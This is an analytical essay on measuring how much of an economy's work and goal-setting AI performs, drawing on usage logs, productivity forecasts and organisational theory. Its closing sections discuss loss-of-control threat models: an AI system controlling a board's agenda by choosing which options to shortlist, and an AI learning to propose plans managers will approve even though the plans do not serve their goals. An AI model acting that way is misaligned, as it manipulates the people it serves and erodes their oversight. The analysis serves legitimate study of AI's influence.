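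Some of those sessions also involve work that exists only because of AI. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A company without agents wouldn't have paid anyone to do this work, so it doesn't belong in the main count. It is also unclear how much of the agents' output anyone checks. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading all of it would take even non-technical employees half of their working week.

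### Comparing the logs with a survey

If usage records measured which tasks people do with AI, records from different companies should roughly agree with one another and with surveys. Bick and colleagues tested this with data from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, and with their own survey of workers, the RPS. For each source, they calculated how AI use divides among 332 work activities, and then correlated the results:

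| | RPS | ChatGPT | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.11 | | |
| Claude | 0.34 | 0.38 | |
| Copilot | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

No correlation reaches 0.4, and a few activities cause most of the disagreement. Over 15% of chats in the ChatGPT data fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. Similarly, 23% of Copilot use falls under gathering information, and 17% of Claude use falls under designing computer systems. In the RPS, the largest activity is directing an organisation's operations, which accounts for 4.1% of AI use there but rounds to zero in the ChatGPT data.

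O*NET defines many tasks by their purpose in a job, but the classifier usually has no information about the user's job. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a paragraph is preparing a legal document, and a scientist who makes the same request is writing up research. In O*NET, the editing is part of those larger tasks. The classifier has only the paragraph and the request, so it labels both chats as editing. As a result, activities with generic names include chats from people in every kind of occupation.

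Respondents to the RPS survey choose from ten activities linked to their occupation, so a lawyer who uses AI mainly for editing may not have that option. Editing makes up only 0.1% of AI use in the survey, a figure that reflects the list of options as much as what people do. The Claude data came out in March 2025, while the survey ran from August 2025 to May 2026, so some of the disagreement between them may also reflect changes in use.

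The logs match the survey better on which activities are common than on how common they are. Rank correlations, which ignore the size of the shares, range from 0.35 to 0.69. Merging the 332 activities into nine broad ones raises the correlation with the RPS to 0.58 for ChatGPT and 0.56 for Claude, but only to 0.20 for Copilot. Bick and colleagues suggest classifying chats by basic activity, such as writing or analysing data, rather than by O*NET task. That would describe AI use more accurately, but estimating the production share would then require the share of time spent on each basic activity, which O*NET doesn't provide.

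Not knowing users' occupations also distorts wage weighting. Anthropic puts marketing managers' pay at about $80 an hour and editors' at $37. If a marketing manager has Claude edit a report and the classifier files the task under editors, the weighting values an hour of that work at $37 instead of about $80.

Anthropic's data suggest that such errors are common. It surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 respondents to a sample of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic plausibly attributes the gap to managers using Claude for other kinds of work. If so, a researcher who infers occupations from chats will assign much of the managers' use to other occupations. Asking users for their job titles would prevent most of these errors.

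### From sessions to a share of national work

Researchers can still estimate the production share from the logs, but only with several assumptions. In an invented country, one AI provider counts 100 million sessions in a week. Everything below the first row is an assumption, except for the total amount of work in the last row, which would come mostly from official statistics.

| Step | Value | Result |
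| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions that the provider logs | 100 million | 100 million sessions |
| Share of sessions that are for work | 30% | 30 million work sessions |
| Provider's part of all AI use at work | 25% | 120 million work sessions |
| Sessions per task, including retries | 1.5 | 80 million tasks |
| Success rate (someone uses the result) | 60% | 48 million tasks |
| Human time per successful task | 1 hour | 48 million task-hours |
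| All work, in hours needed without AI | 3.6 billion | 1.3% of task-hours |

This is AI's part before subtracting human effort. If people spent 12 minutes on each of the 80 million tasks instructing the AI and checking its work, they would spend 16 million hours in total, and subtracting those hours would reduce AI's part to 0.9%.

Scaling up one provider's records from 30 million to 120 million sessions assumes that other companies' customers use AI for the same things. The low correlations between ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot use make that doubtful. The provider's share of all use is also hard to measure. Iscenko and colleagues adjust for Gemini's popularity in different countries using StatCounter web-traffic data, but website visits include private use and leave out software that calls a model directly.

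Usage logs can count one task more than once. If someone gives up on one chat and starts again, the log shows two sessions. If they start again with a different company's chatbot, neither company can tell that both sessions were for the same task. API records make the overcounting worse because Google counts each request and its response as one interaction, so an agent that sends 200 requests to finish one job would be counted 200 times.

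Anthropic (2026) estimates whether Claude succeeded at a task by asking Claude questions about the transcript, but the transcript cannot show whether a client later rejected the work. Anthropic also found that Claude succeeds less often at tasks that would take a person longer, so multiplying the average time by the average success rate overstates AI's contribution. Suppose half of the tasks would take a person 10 minutes and Claude succeeds at 90% of them, while the other half would take 110 minutes and Claude succeeds at 30% of them. The averages are one hour and 60%, as in the table, and multiplying them gives 36 minutes of successful work per attempted task. The correct figure is 21 minutes, because the long tasks usually fail. Using it would reduce the country's share from 1.3% to 0.8%.

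These errors multiply. If each of the five assumptions is off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, so the true share could be from 0.2% to 10%. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel, and the typical error is a factor of about 2.5 (1.5 to the power of √5), which gives a range from 0.5% to 3.3%. The errors may be related, though, because the same language model often judges whether the conversation was for work, whether it succeeded and how long the task would have taken.

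A better approach is to take the total from a survey and use the logs only to divide it among tasks. Bick and colleagues show that chat shares can support an estimate of the overall productivity gain if a researcher multiplies them by a separate estimate of how much work AI assists. The same reasoning works for the production share:

production share = assisted share of work × Σ (task's share of chats × AI's part when used)

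If a survey finds that AI assists 6% of work, and the assisted work in the logs is half writing, where AI does 40% of the work, and half analysis, where it does 20%, then AI does an average of 30% of the assisted work. Its share of production is 6% × 30%, or 1.8%. The provider's share of the market then affects the estimate only through the mix of tasks. This version still assumes that an hour of assisted work generates the same number of chats for every task. It also misses work by agents that no worker reports in a survey, so that work needs a separate estimate from the logs.

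### What the records leave out

ATLAS misses some of the most important uses of AI at work. Its task data exclude the paid Gemini API, including companies' use of it through Google Cloud, because Google doesn't log the content of those requests. They also exclude Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs, and Antigravity, Google's product for coding with agents. A company that processes thousands of invoices overnight would probably use a paid service, so ATLAS is least informative about the work that firms are most likely to have automated completely.

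Iscenko and colleagues report finding no evidence in ATLAS that AI is about to cause mass automation of white-collar work. They acknowledge that the data may under-represent company use, which weakens this finding considerably. The original OpenAI and Anthropic studies also left out employers' accounts, although Bick and colleagues note that both companies have since released data on business use.

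The logs also contain no information about people who don't use AI, so editing could make up 15% of chats whether 1% or 50% of workers use AI. A short sample can also misrepresent the year. Iscenko and colleagues' ATLAS sample covers two weeks that include the US tax deadline of 15 April. In Anthropic's data, tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. Multiplying the ATLAS sample by 26 to estimate a full year would therefore greatly exaggerate how much tax work people do with AI.

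### What outside researchers would need

Google allows only a small internal team to use the ATLAS dataset. Bick and colleagues had to leave Gemini out of their comparison because its task-level data are not public. The most useful release would be a monthly count of sessions and users for each task, country and product, because shares alone can't be added up across companies. The companies would also need to agree on what counts as one session and say how much usage data they drop to protect privacy, since deleting small clusters removes rare tasks first.

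Researchers could not check the classification from counts alone. They would need to run their own classifier on a sample of conversations inside the company's systems and export only totals for groups large enough to protect people's identities. They would not have to read the conversations. Two companies could also run each other's classifiers on their own logs, which would show how much of the difference between the ChatGPT and Claude results comes from the users and how much from the classifiers.

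Neither of these would reveal users' occupations or what they did with the output. Anthropic's linked survey shows that a company can connect users' answers to their sessions while protecting their privacy. A similar survey could ask a random sample of users, a day after a work session, what their job is, whether they used the result, and how long they spent checking it. Customers of paid business services would have to agree to take part, and they could report how many staff hours the same work took before they automated it.

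## Turning a share of tasks into a share of value

As the bakery example showed, pay is only part of value added, so to convert a share of the wage bill into a share of value, we multiply it by labour's share of income. Responses to the Real-Time Population Survey imply that AI saves 2.1% of task-hours. If those hours are paid at the average rate and labour's share is 57%, they are worth 1.2% of value added. Prices are harder to account for, because a task usually gets cheaper once AI can do it, and there is more than one right way to value it.

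### Old prices and new prices

Suppose an economy consists of two tasks, and people charge $50 for each. AI then takes over one of them for $1. At that price customers may want more of it, so the table also covers the case where they buy four times as much:

| | AI's share at old prices | AI's share at new prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same volume as before | $50 of $100, or 50% | $1 of $51, or 2% |
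| Four times the volume | $200 of $250, or 80% | $4 of $54, or 7% |

The old-price figures measure how much of what the economy now makes would have to come from human work if there were no AI. Someone who wants to know how much work has moved from people to machines needs these figures. The production share is one of them, because it values AI's work at the pay of the people who would have done it. A tax authority that wants to know where income arises needs the new-price figures, which measure how today's spending divides between AI and people.

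The 80% includes three extra units that nobody bought when they cost $50. Under the rule for work that people would not have paid for, those units go on a separate line and the main count stays at 50%.

Statisticians face the same choice when they measure the growth of real output, which is the sum of quantities valued at fixed prices. In the fourfold case, output grows by 150% at old prices (from $100 to $250) and by 6% at new prices (from $51 to $54). A Fisher index takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives 63%. *AI Dark Output*, an essay in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, points out that the BEA uses a chained version, which updates the prices every year. If the price fell from $50 to $1 over many years, and each 1% fall raised the volume by a constant percentage, a chained index would show growth of about 40%.

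Each of these figures is valid, but switching between them in one series would mislead. If a statistical office moved its base year from before AI to after it, AI's share at constant prices would drop from 80% to 7% without any change in how work was divided between people and AI. A long series therefore needs a fixed base year from before AI, and should be published with the share at current prices.

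New prices also depend on competition. Suppose only one company could supply the AI, and it charged $45 for the task, which still cost $1 to do. AI's share of spending would be 47%, and $44 of the price would be profit.

### Hulten's theorem

Growth forecasters want to know how much more the economy can produce, which neither share gives directly. Most of them use a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

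gain in total productivity = Σ (activity's sales ÷ GDP) × activity's productivity gain

Total productivity here means *total factor productivity*, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. If an activity with sales of 5% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, the whole economy becomes 0.5% more productive. Only the activity's sales and its productivity gain matter, because in a well-functioning market people and machines are already where they add the most, so moving a few of them after a small change adds almost nothing.

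That reasoning holds only if markets are competitive, so that prices reflect costs, and the change is small. The theorem also assumes that the economy's total labour and capital are fixed, and it does not account for new goods.

AI may break the second condition badly. In the two-task economy, a cut from $50 to $49 fits the theorem well, but a cut to $1 does not. After the cut to $1, the old $100 budget buys 1.96 times as much if people want the two tasks in fixed proportions, and about 7 times as much if they keep spending half of their budget on each task. The old spending shares are the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't use them to determine which answer is right.

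The assumption of fixed capital matters over longer periods. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, model the Australian economy after roughly two decades of generative AI, with 97 occupations in 45 industries. Workers use AI for 46.7% of the tasks that people did before, and machines take over another 9.1%. GDP ends up 29.8% higher, but only about a third of that comes from doing tasks more productively. The rest comes from extra investment and from people and capital moving to other uses. Consumption rises by only 16.2%, because the extra investment has to come out of the extra output. These figures depend heavily on how many tasks are assumed to have huge gains, and a more generous assumption roughly doubles the increase in GDP.

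### Two forecasts from one formula

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first released in 2024, applies Hulten's theorem to AI. His calculation runs as follows:

1. AI could help with tasks that make up 20% of the economy, going by exposure scores.
2. Using it would pay for itself in 23% of those, which leaves 20% × 23% = 4.6%.
3. Where firms use it, it saves 27% of labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so the saving on the whole task is 27% × 53.5% = 14.4%.
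4. Total productivity therefore rises by 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66%, over ten years.

The 4.6% figure is the closest to a production share, because it is the share of work AI would have a part in. The 0.66% figure is how much AI adds to output, though people often quote it as a measure of AI's role in the economy.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8% over ten years, about ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two sets of inputs side by side. The last column below shows what Acemoglu's 0.66% would become with only that one input changed:

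| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |

Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and profitability for another third. Aghion and Bunel's 60% exposure figure is also their least secure input. It comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require, and it is a share of tasks. Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar as long as exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors.

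They have a better case on profitability. Acemoglu's figure of 23% for the share worth automating comes from a study of computer vision at the costs of the time, and using it for a ten-year forecast amounts to assuming AI will not get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel use the same study's projections with computing costs falling by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within a decade. Changing only that input gives an estimate of 1.4%, and also using Arnon's 40% for exposure gives 2.9%.

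The savings figures come from a handful of experiments with early tools, and they mix two units, time saved and output per hour. A worker who finishes an hour's work in 36 minutes saves 40% of the time but produces 67% more per hour. The difference hardly matters for small gains, but for large ones it can determine the forecast. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Acemoglu's estimate with an Anthropic one from January 2026 and finds that both cover about the same share of the wage bill, 18–20%. But Anthropic's assumes that AI makes tasks 9 to 12 times faster, while the experiments Acemoglu used found 1.2 to 1.6 times. Anthropic's headline result was 1.8 percentage points of growth a year, which fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 after adjustments for failed tasks and new bottlenecks.

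A tenfold speed-up saves 90% of the time, 3.3 times Acemoglu's 27%. On the logarithmic scale that economists often use for productivity, the same speed-up is 2.3, or 8.5 times 0.27. Readers of such a forecast therefore need to know which unit it uses.

The spread of estimates has not narrowed since 2024. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, build up their estimate from 65 US industries and find gains of up to 0.9 percentage points a year. Korinek and co-authors (2026; figures also listed by the MIT Stone Center) give three scenarios, with total gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over the six years to 2030. The extreme scenario assumes that AI affects half of all tasks and that firms use it in 60% of the cases where it applies.

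### When the remaining tasks hold the value

In the two-task economy, people could not do without the task that AI left to them, so nearly all spending went to it once AI's task became very cheap. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". Output needs every task, so an unlimited supply of some cannot make up for a shortage of the rest.

How strongly this works depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If a task's price falls by 1% relative to other tasks, its relative volume rises by about σ percent. In the simplest case, AI takes over tasks that made up a fraction *a* of all spending, and their price relative to human tasks falls from 1 to *p*. Then

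AI's share of value = *a* × *p*^(1−σ) ÷ (*a* × *p*^(1−σ) + 1 − *a*)

If AI takes over 90% of the work, the formula gives these shares:

| Price of AI's tasks relative to human tasks | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 47% | 74% | 90% | 99% |
| 1/100 | 8% | 47% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1/10,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 90% | over 99.9% |

When σ is below 1, AI's share of value shrinks as AI gets cheaper, even though it does at least as much work. In the earlier example, a fiftyfold fall in price brought a fourfold rise in volume, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.35. At a σ of 0, output is also limited. If AI did its 90% for free, the same people could all move to the remaining 10% and produce at most ten times as much.

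Jones and Tonetti assume a σ below 1. They cite an estimate of 0.4–0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, though that is not the elasticity between tasks. In their simulation, AI and other automation speed up growth, but output is only 4% above its old trend after twenty years and 19% after forty. Labour's share of income eventually rises to 100% if people keep a small set of tasks forever, while capital's share does if machines take over every task. Output per person looks much the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so we won't be able to tell from growth figures which case applies for a long time. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are very preliminary, largely because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each sector's work machines already do.

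Firms can redesign work to get around a bottleneck. Suppose an insurance claim takes 54 minutes of processing, which AI can take over, and 6 minutes for a person to approve the result. However cheap the AI gets, the office can handle at most ten times as many claims with the same staff. If a person approves only one claim in twenty, the average human time falls to 18 seconds and the office can handle up to 200 times as many claims, but more bad decisions get through. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for new ways of doing a task, such as ploughing with a GPS-guided tractor, but its list of tasks is fixed, so an office in the model could speed up approval but couldn't remove it.

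Redesign can also make the human part more valuable. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, argues that when AI takes over some of a person's tasks, the person has more time for the others and may do them better. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can think harder about strategy, which is worth a lot if strategy decides the case. Firms also redesign jobs. When AI reads the scans, a hospital can have its radiologists both advise doctors and oversee the AI, or split those roles between specialists. Gans points out that studies that assume fixed job descriptions miss these effects, so their estimates can be too high or too low.

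A low share of value for AI is therefore weak evidence that AI matters little. With σ at 0.5 and AI's price at a ten-thousandth of the human price, AI would receive 8% of spending while doing at least nine-tenths of the work. The other 92% would go to the people who do the remaining tasks, which means the economy would still depend heavily on them. This share doesn't measure how many of these people there are or how long firms will need them.

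### What AI capital earns

Economists can also estimate AI's share of value without task lists, by measuring what the owners of AI systems earn. In a competitive market, the rent on a machine approximates what it adds to output, just as an hourly wage approximates what an hour of work adds. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, treats AI as a bundle of software, data and computing power and proposes tracking its share of income.

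No official series contains that share. Statistical offices divide AI among the categories of software, computers and data. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics, makes AI a separate type of software, according to *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025). But in their surveys, the offices mostly ask firms whether they use AI, not how much they spend on it.

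Few firms own the AI they use. When an insurer buys a server and a program, its accounts show an investment, and any income from them counts as the insurer's capital income. When it pays for a cloud model by the request, statisticians treat the bill as a running expense, like electricity. Suppose the insurer pays its staff $12 million, earns $0.6 million from its own AI systems and spends $1.8 million on cloud AI. Its recorded AI income is 5% of the wage bill. Bontadini and colleagues propose counting the cloud payments as rent for capital that somebody else owns, which would raise the share to 20%.

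The missing $1.8 million appears in the AI company's accounts. The two errors roughly cancel for a whole country, so the national share may be about right even though the industry figures make it look as if only technology companies use AI. They don't cancel if the AI company is abroad, because the payment is then an import. Bontadini and colleagues add that the national figure may overstate capital's share if AI companies earn monopoly profits.

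The 2025 rules fix part of this. A firm should now record an investment when it leases dedicated cloud hardware on a long contract and bears the risk of operating it, or when it buys a software licence for a year or more. Neither rule covers paying per request, which is how most firms get their AI.

**What a rising or falling share means.** The elasticity of substitution returns here, this time between AI capital and labour:

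ln(AI's income ÷ labour's income) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(wage ÷ rental price of AI)

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, is 0.5 and AI's rental price halves relative to wages, firms use 41% more AI per worker, but AI's income relative to labour's falls by 29%. AI's share of income can therefore fall while its use spreads. The handful of companies that build the leading models now also make most of the investment, so national figures may largely describe those companies.

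**Faulty price indexes.** Statisticians estimate firms' use of AI by dividing spending by a price index, so any error in the index carries over to the estimate. Bontadini and colleagues collected the launch prices of 21 models from March 2023 to March 2026. The price of a token, a chunk of text of about three-quarters of a word, fell by 24.5% a year. After they adjusted for the models' growing capability, the fall was 38.5% a year. If spending on AI doubles in a year, the first index implies that use grew by a factor of 2.6, and the second implies 3.3.

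The correction is surely in the right direction, since a token from a better model is worth more, but its size is doubtful. It divides the price by the model's score on Epoch AI's capability index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so GPT-5 counts as 15% more capable. But the scale has no natural zero, so one could just as well subtract 100 from every score, which would make GPT-5 67% more capable and change the price index a lot. The gap between the two trends also implies that capability grew by about 23% a year, roughly twice what the index's 15 points a year would give. And with so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted decline runs from 14% to 56% a year.

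Price indexes for the services that AI replaces may cause larger errors. For example, a law firm might write 100 wills at $150 each and handle 100 disputes at $1,000 each, for total receipts of $115,000. If its clients then start writing their wills with AI for $0.50 each, the firm's receipts fall to $100,000 and its average fee rises from $575 to $1,000. A statistician who divides receipts by an index of average fees will conclude that prices rose by 74% and legal output fell by half, even though people have as many wills and settled disputes as before. SemiAnalysis argues that official figures for services are prone to this kind of error because there is no standard unit of legal work.

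SemiAnalysis overstates the effect on GDP in another example, where it claims that GDP falls by $9,990 when a firm stops buying a $10,000 personnel service and does the work itself with $10 worth of AI. The service was an input, so dropping it raises the firm's own value added by $9,990, which offsets most of the supplier's loss. GDP at current prices falls only when the firm passes the saving on to its customers, and then a good price index would show lower prices instead of lower output. The example works better for a household, whose purchases are part of GDP.

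### Work that nobody used to pay for

Some of the work AI does is work nobody was paid to do before, so there is no earlier wage to value it by. If the cost of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, a company that used to commission ten a year may run 500. Those 500 reviews are worth $1 million at the old price but $1,000 at the new one. SemiAnalysis expects such new work to outgrow the work that AI takes over from people, but it describes its evidence that much of current use is new work as anecdotal.

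The company didn't want the 490 extra reviews at $2,000 each but does want them at $2, so together they are worth between $980 and $980,000. It could narrow that range by charging some randomly chosen teams $20 per review and others $200. The number of reviews each group ordered would show how many are worth at least that price. For private use, where the service is often free, Coyle and Poquiz list similar methods: choice experiments, the price of the paid version, or the cost of providing the service.

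The extra reviews first appear in GDP only as a $980 bill for AI. If they later lead to a better drug or prevent a failed project, the benefit will show up in the company's sales or profits, and so in measured productivity, but nobody will be able to trace it to the reviews.

Work that lasts for years is harder to value. Statisticians count a new program or a film as an investment and value it at its market price or at what it cost to make. An AI system can produce a program for a few dollars, and a program that a company keeps for its own use has no market price. It is then valued at cost and adds almost nothing to measured investment, even if it does the same job as one that took ten programmers a year. Coyle and Poquiz think it is unclear how the present framework should treat such output. Until there is a convention, the safest course is to record the cost and, separately, an estimate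 of what people would have charged for the same program.

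## Deciding what counts as setting an end

Estimating the end-setting share starts with a list of decisions about goals. This list is hard to draw up because most ends, like the chauffeur's trip to the airport, are also means to something else. A sales target is an end for the sales team, who take it as given and plan their calls around it. For the board, it is a means of making a profit, and the shareholders may want the profit only to pay for their retirement.

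*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) arranges goals on four levels. Operational goals are routine and easy to check, such as calling 40 customers today. They serve tactical goals, which serve broad, long-term strategic goals. Ideals are at the top and explain why an organisation or a person wants any of the rest.

### Fixing the level before counting

Suppose an insurer has a yearly wage bill of $10 million, and that its decisions on each level direct all of that work:

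| Decision | Number per year | Made by AI | Work each one governs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which kinds of insurance to sell | 1 | 0 | $10 million |
| A region's sales target for the quarter | 40 | 20 | $250,000 |
| A team's list of customers to call today | 10,000 | 10,000 | $1,000 |

AI makes 10,020 of the 10,041 decisions, or 99.8%. Weighting each decision by the work it governs lowers AI's share to 50%, but this counts every dollar of wages three times, once per level. If the insurer split each call list into a list of whom to call and a list of what to offer, and AI wrote both, the weighted share would rise to 62.5%, even though nobody would have any more or less say over what the company is for. Measuring one level at a time gives 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on the level.

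Anyone estimating the share should therefore name the organisation or person whose ends they are studying, pick one level, and count each dollar of work once. To check whether a decision belongs on the level of ends, they can ask whether two directors who accept all of the insurer's higher goals and agree on the facts could still disagree about it. Directors who both want the highest profit over five years and agree on how customers will respond should also agree on the sales target, so the target is a means. They could still disagree about whether to insure flood-prone towns at a loss, because that depends on what they think the company is for.

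The test can also pick out decisions that look like routine work. "Treat customers fairly" does not determine whether to pay doubtful claims quickly or hold them back to keep premiums low. If the directors never decide this and an AI system does so across 50,000 claims, the system has in effect set the company's policy. Chin and colleagues allow for unstated goals that an observer has to infer from behaviour. This policy should count as a single decision that governs all the claims work.

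### Formal and real authority

Once the level is fixed, we still have to determine who has real authority over each decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* why people with the right to decide so often approve whatever their subordinates propose.

In their model, a principal holds the right to choose a project, and an agent investigates the options and proposes one. The principal can investigate too, but it takes effort. If she learns how good the projects are, she picks her favourite. If she doesn't, choosing for herself is dangerous, because she can't tell the projects apart and at least one would be disastrous. She therefore approves the agent's favourite, which is good for her on average because their interests overlap. In that case the agent has real authority over the choice, although the principal keeps the formal authority.

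Suppose the agent is an AI system. Let *e* be the chance that it finds a good option and *α* the chance that its proposal is the one the manager would choose if she had the same information. Her favourite is worth 100 to her and any other proposal is worth nothing. If she doesn't investigate, her expected value is 100*αe*, so investigating is worth 100(1 − *αe*) to her, which falls as the AI gets better.

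Suppose *α* is 90%, and succeeding in her investigation with probability *E* costs her 50*E*². She then does best by choosing *E* = 1 − *αe*:

| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the AI finds a good option | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that the manager learns enough to decide | 55% | 10% |
| Chance that she approves the AI's proposal without knowing | 22.5% | 90% |
| Her expected gain after the cost of investigating | 60 | 90.5 |

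The AI's real authority quadruples, although the manager's rights and the overlap of interests do not change. The manager is also much better off.

Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that increase an agent's real authority. A principal who supervises many agents has less time for each, and one who must decide quickly investigates less. Both conditions are likely when one manager oversees dozens of AI systems that produce proposals in seconds. Another part of the model fits AI less well. Human agents put in less effort when they expect their boss to overrule them, which gives the boss a reason not to interfere. Overruling software doesn't reduce its effort, so a manager of AI systems doesn't have this reason to hold back.

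The model also assumes that the agent's preferred option never seriously harms the principal. If an AI system might propose something ruinous, it no longer makes sense to approve its proposals blindly. Aghion and Tirole note that the principal can then withhold approval until the agent supplies evidence that rules out the harmful option, which works only if she can verify the evidence.

AI systems rarely have formal authority. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority In Organizations*, model firms in which human subordinates never have it either. The boss promises to ratify their decisions but can break the promise. An AI system that sets sales targets is in the same position. If we counted only formal authority, the end-setting share would be near zero almost everywhere, whatever AI systems did, so the share has to be based on real authority.

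Routine approval of an AI system's plans doesn't show that the system has the authority to set ends. *Rubber stamp errors* distinguishes powerful rubber stamps from powerless ones. If subordinates know that their boss would reject a bad plan, they may propose only plans she likes, and she will approve everything while remaining in charge. An AI system trained on past approvals might likewise learn to propose what its manager wants, or it might learn which plans she will approve even though they don't serve her goals.

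A principal can also let an agent start a project and keep the power to stop it later. If stopping a project costs $50,000, she will tolerate any project that is less than $50,000 worse than the alternative. If she lets one continue, we can infer that she considers it at most $50,000 worse, but not that she would have chosen it herself.

### The parts of a decision

Real authority is easier to observe if we divide each decision into parts and record who does each one:

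| Part | What an observer can record | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raising the question | Who put the goal up for discussion | No | Yes |
| Producing options | Who wrote the list, and what they left out | No | Yes |
| Ranking | Who ordered or scored the options | No | Yes |
| Choosing | Whose selection took effect | Yes | Yes |
| Vetoing | Who blocked an option that would otherwise have won | Yes | Yes |
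| Revising | Who later changed or dropped the goal | Yes | Yes |

The narrow reading covers acts that settle a goal, and the broad one adds acts that influence which goal people choose. Suppose the insurer makes ten equally important decisions about its goals in a year. An AI system ranks the options in eight of them. Among those eight, it also raises the question in two, writes the options in six and makes the choice in one. Its end-setting share is 10% on the narrow reading and 80% on the broad one.

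The narrow figure is too low if the directors take whatever is at the top of the list. The broad figure is too high. Assistants and consultants have always prepared options for boards, and few people would say that a consultant who wrote a list set the company's goals, especially if another consultant would have written the same one. A better version of the broad reading counts AI's part only if the decision would have been different with a competent person doing that part. If that is true of three of the ten decisions, the share is 30%. This figure is harder to obtain than the other two because someone has to find out what would have happened without the AI.

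### Coalitions and committees

Many goals are set by groups rather than individuals. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyse such groups with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They focus on *decisive coalitions*, sets of participants whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

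They identify three ways AI can erode people's collective control. People can lose their say, AI systems can gain one, or AI systems can control the agenda by shaping which options reach the people who choose.

In a hypothetical company, an AI system advises a committee of three directors, A, B and C. Any two directors can settle a decision. The company then changes the rules and gives the AI a vote, so that a proposal needs three votes out of four. The table shows that change and some alternatives. Its last column gives the AI's share of voting power under the Banzhaf index, a standard measure. The index counts how often each member could change the result by switching sides, across every possible combination of votes. The AI's share is its count divided by the total for all members.

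| Rule | Minimal decisive coalitions | AI's voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two of three directors decide | AB, AC, BC | 0% |
| AI gets a vote, and three of four votes decide | ABC, AB+AI, AC+AI, BC+AI | 25% |
| AI gets a vote, and its side wins ties | ABC, A+AI, B+AI, C+AI | 50% |
| B and C lose their votes | A | 0% |
| AI shortlists two options, and two of three directors choose | AB+AI, AC+AI, BC+AI | 40% |

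Before the change, A and B could enter the flood insurance market over C's objection. Afterwards they also need the AI's vote, so the AI can block any proposal on which the directors disagree. It still needs two directors to pass a proposal, or only one if its side also wins ties.

The last row describes agenda control. Suppose the directors rank three new products as follows:

- A prefers flood insurance, then cyber, then pet.
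- B prefers cyber, then pet, then flood.
- C prefers pet, then flood, then cyber.

Flood beats cyber by two votes to one, cyber beats pet, and pet beats flood. The AI can therefore get any of the three products chosen by deciding which two to shortlist, and a majority of the directors will have voted for the winner each time. An observer who looked only at the votes would find the same coalitions as in the first row and conclude that the AI has no power. The coalitions in the last row appear only if we ask who can secure a product from the full range of possibilities. By that standard, controlling the shortlist gives the AI more power than a vote does.

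The directors could protect themselves by adding products to the list, but they can add only products they think of. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes because people don't know about the options the AI excluded.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. A minimum of two would rule out giving the AI a tie-breaking vote, because the AI and one director could then decide together, but it would allow the shortlist, because every coalition there includes two directors. Policymakers would therefore also need a rule about who writes the options.

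Their formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. This condition alone doesn't distinguish control by AI from other arrangements, because it holds both when director A decides everything and when all three directors have to agree. The measure therefore also has to include who is in the coalition.

The Banzhaf index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If B and C always follow the AI's advice because they know less than it does, the AI controls two votes under the original rule, even though it has no power in the table. Coalitions based on an organisation's rules reflect formal authority, so an estimate of the end-setting share should use coalitions based on how members actually behave.

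### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway. They separate the entity that sets a goal from the system that pursues it. A thermostat is part of the system, because a person chooses the temperature. A delivery company sets its drivers' routes, while the drivers set smaller goals within them.

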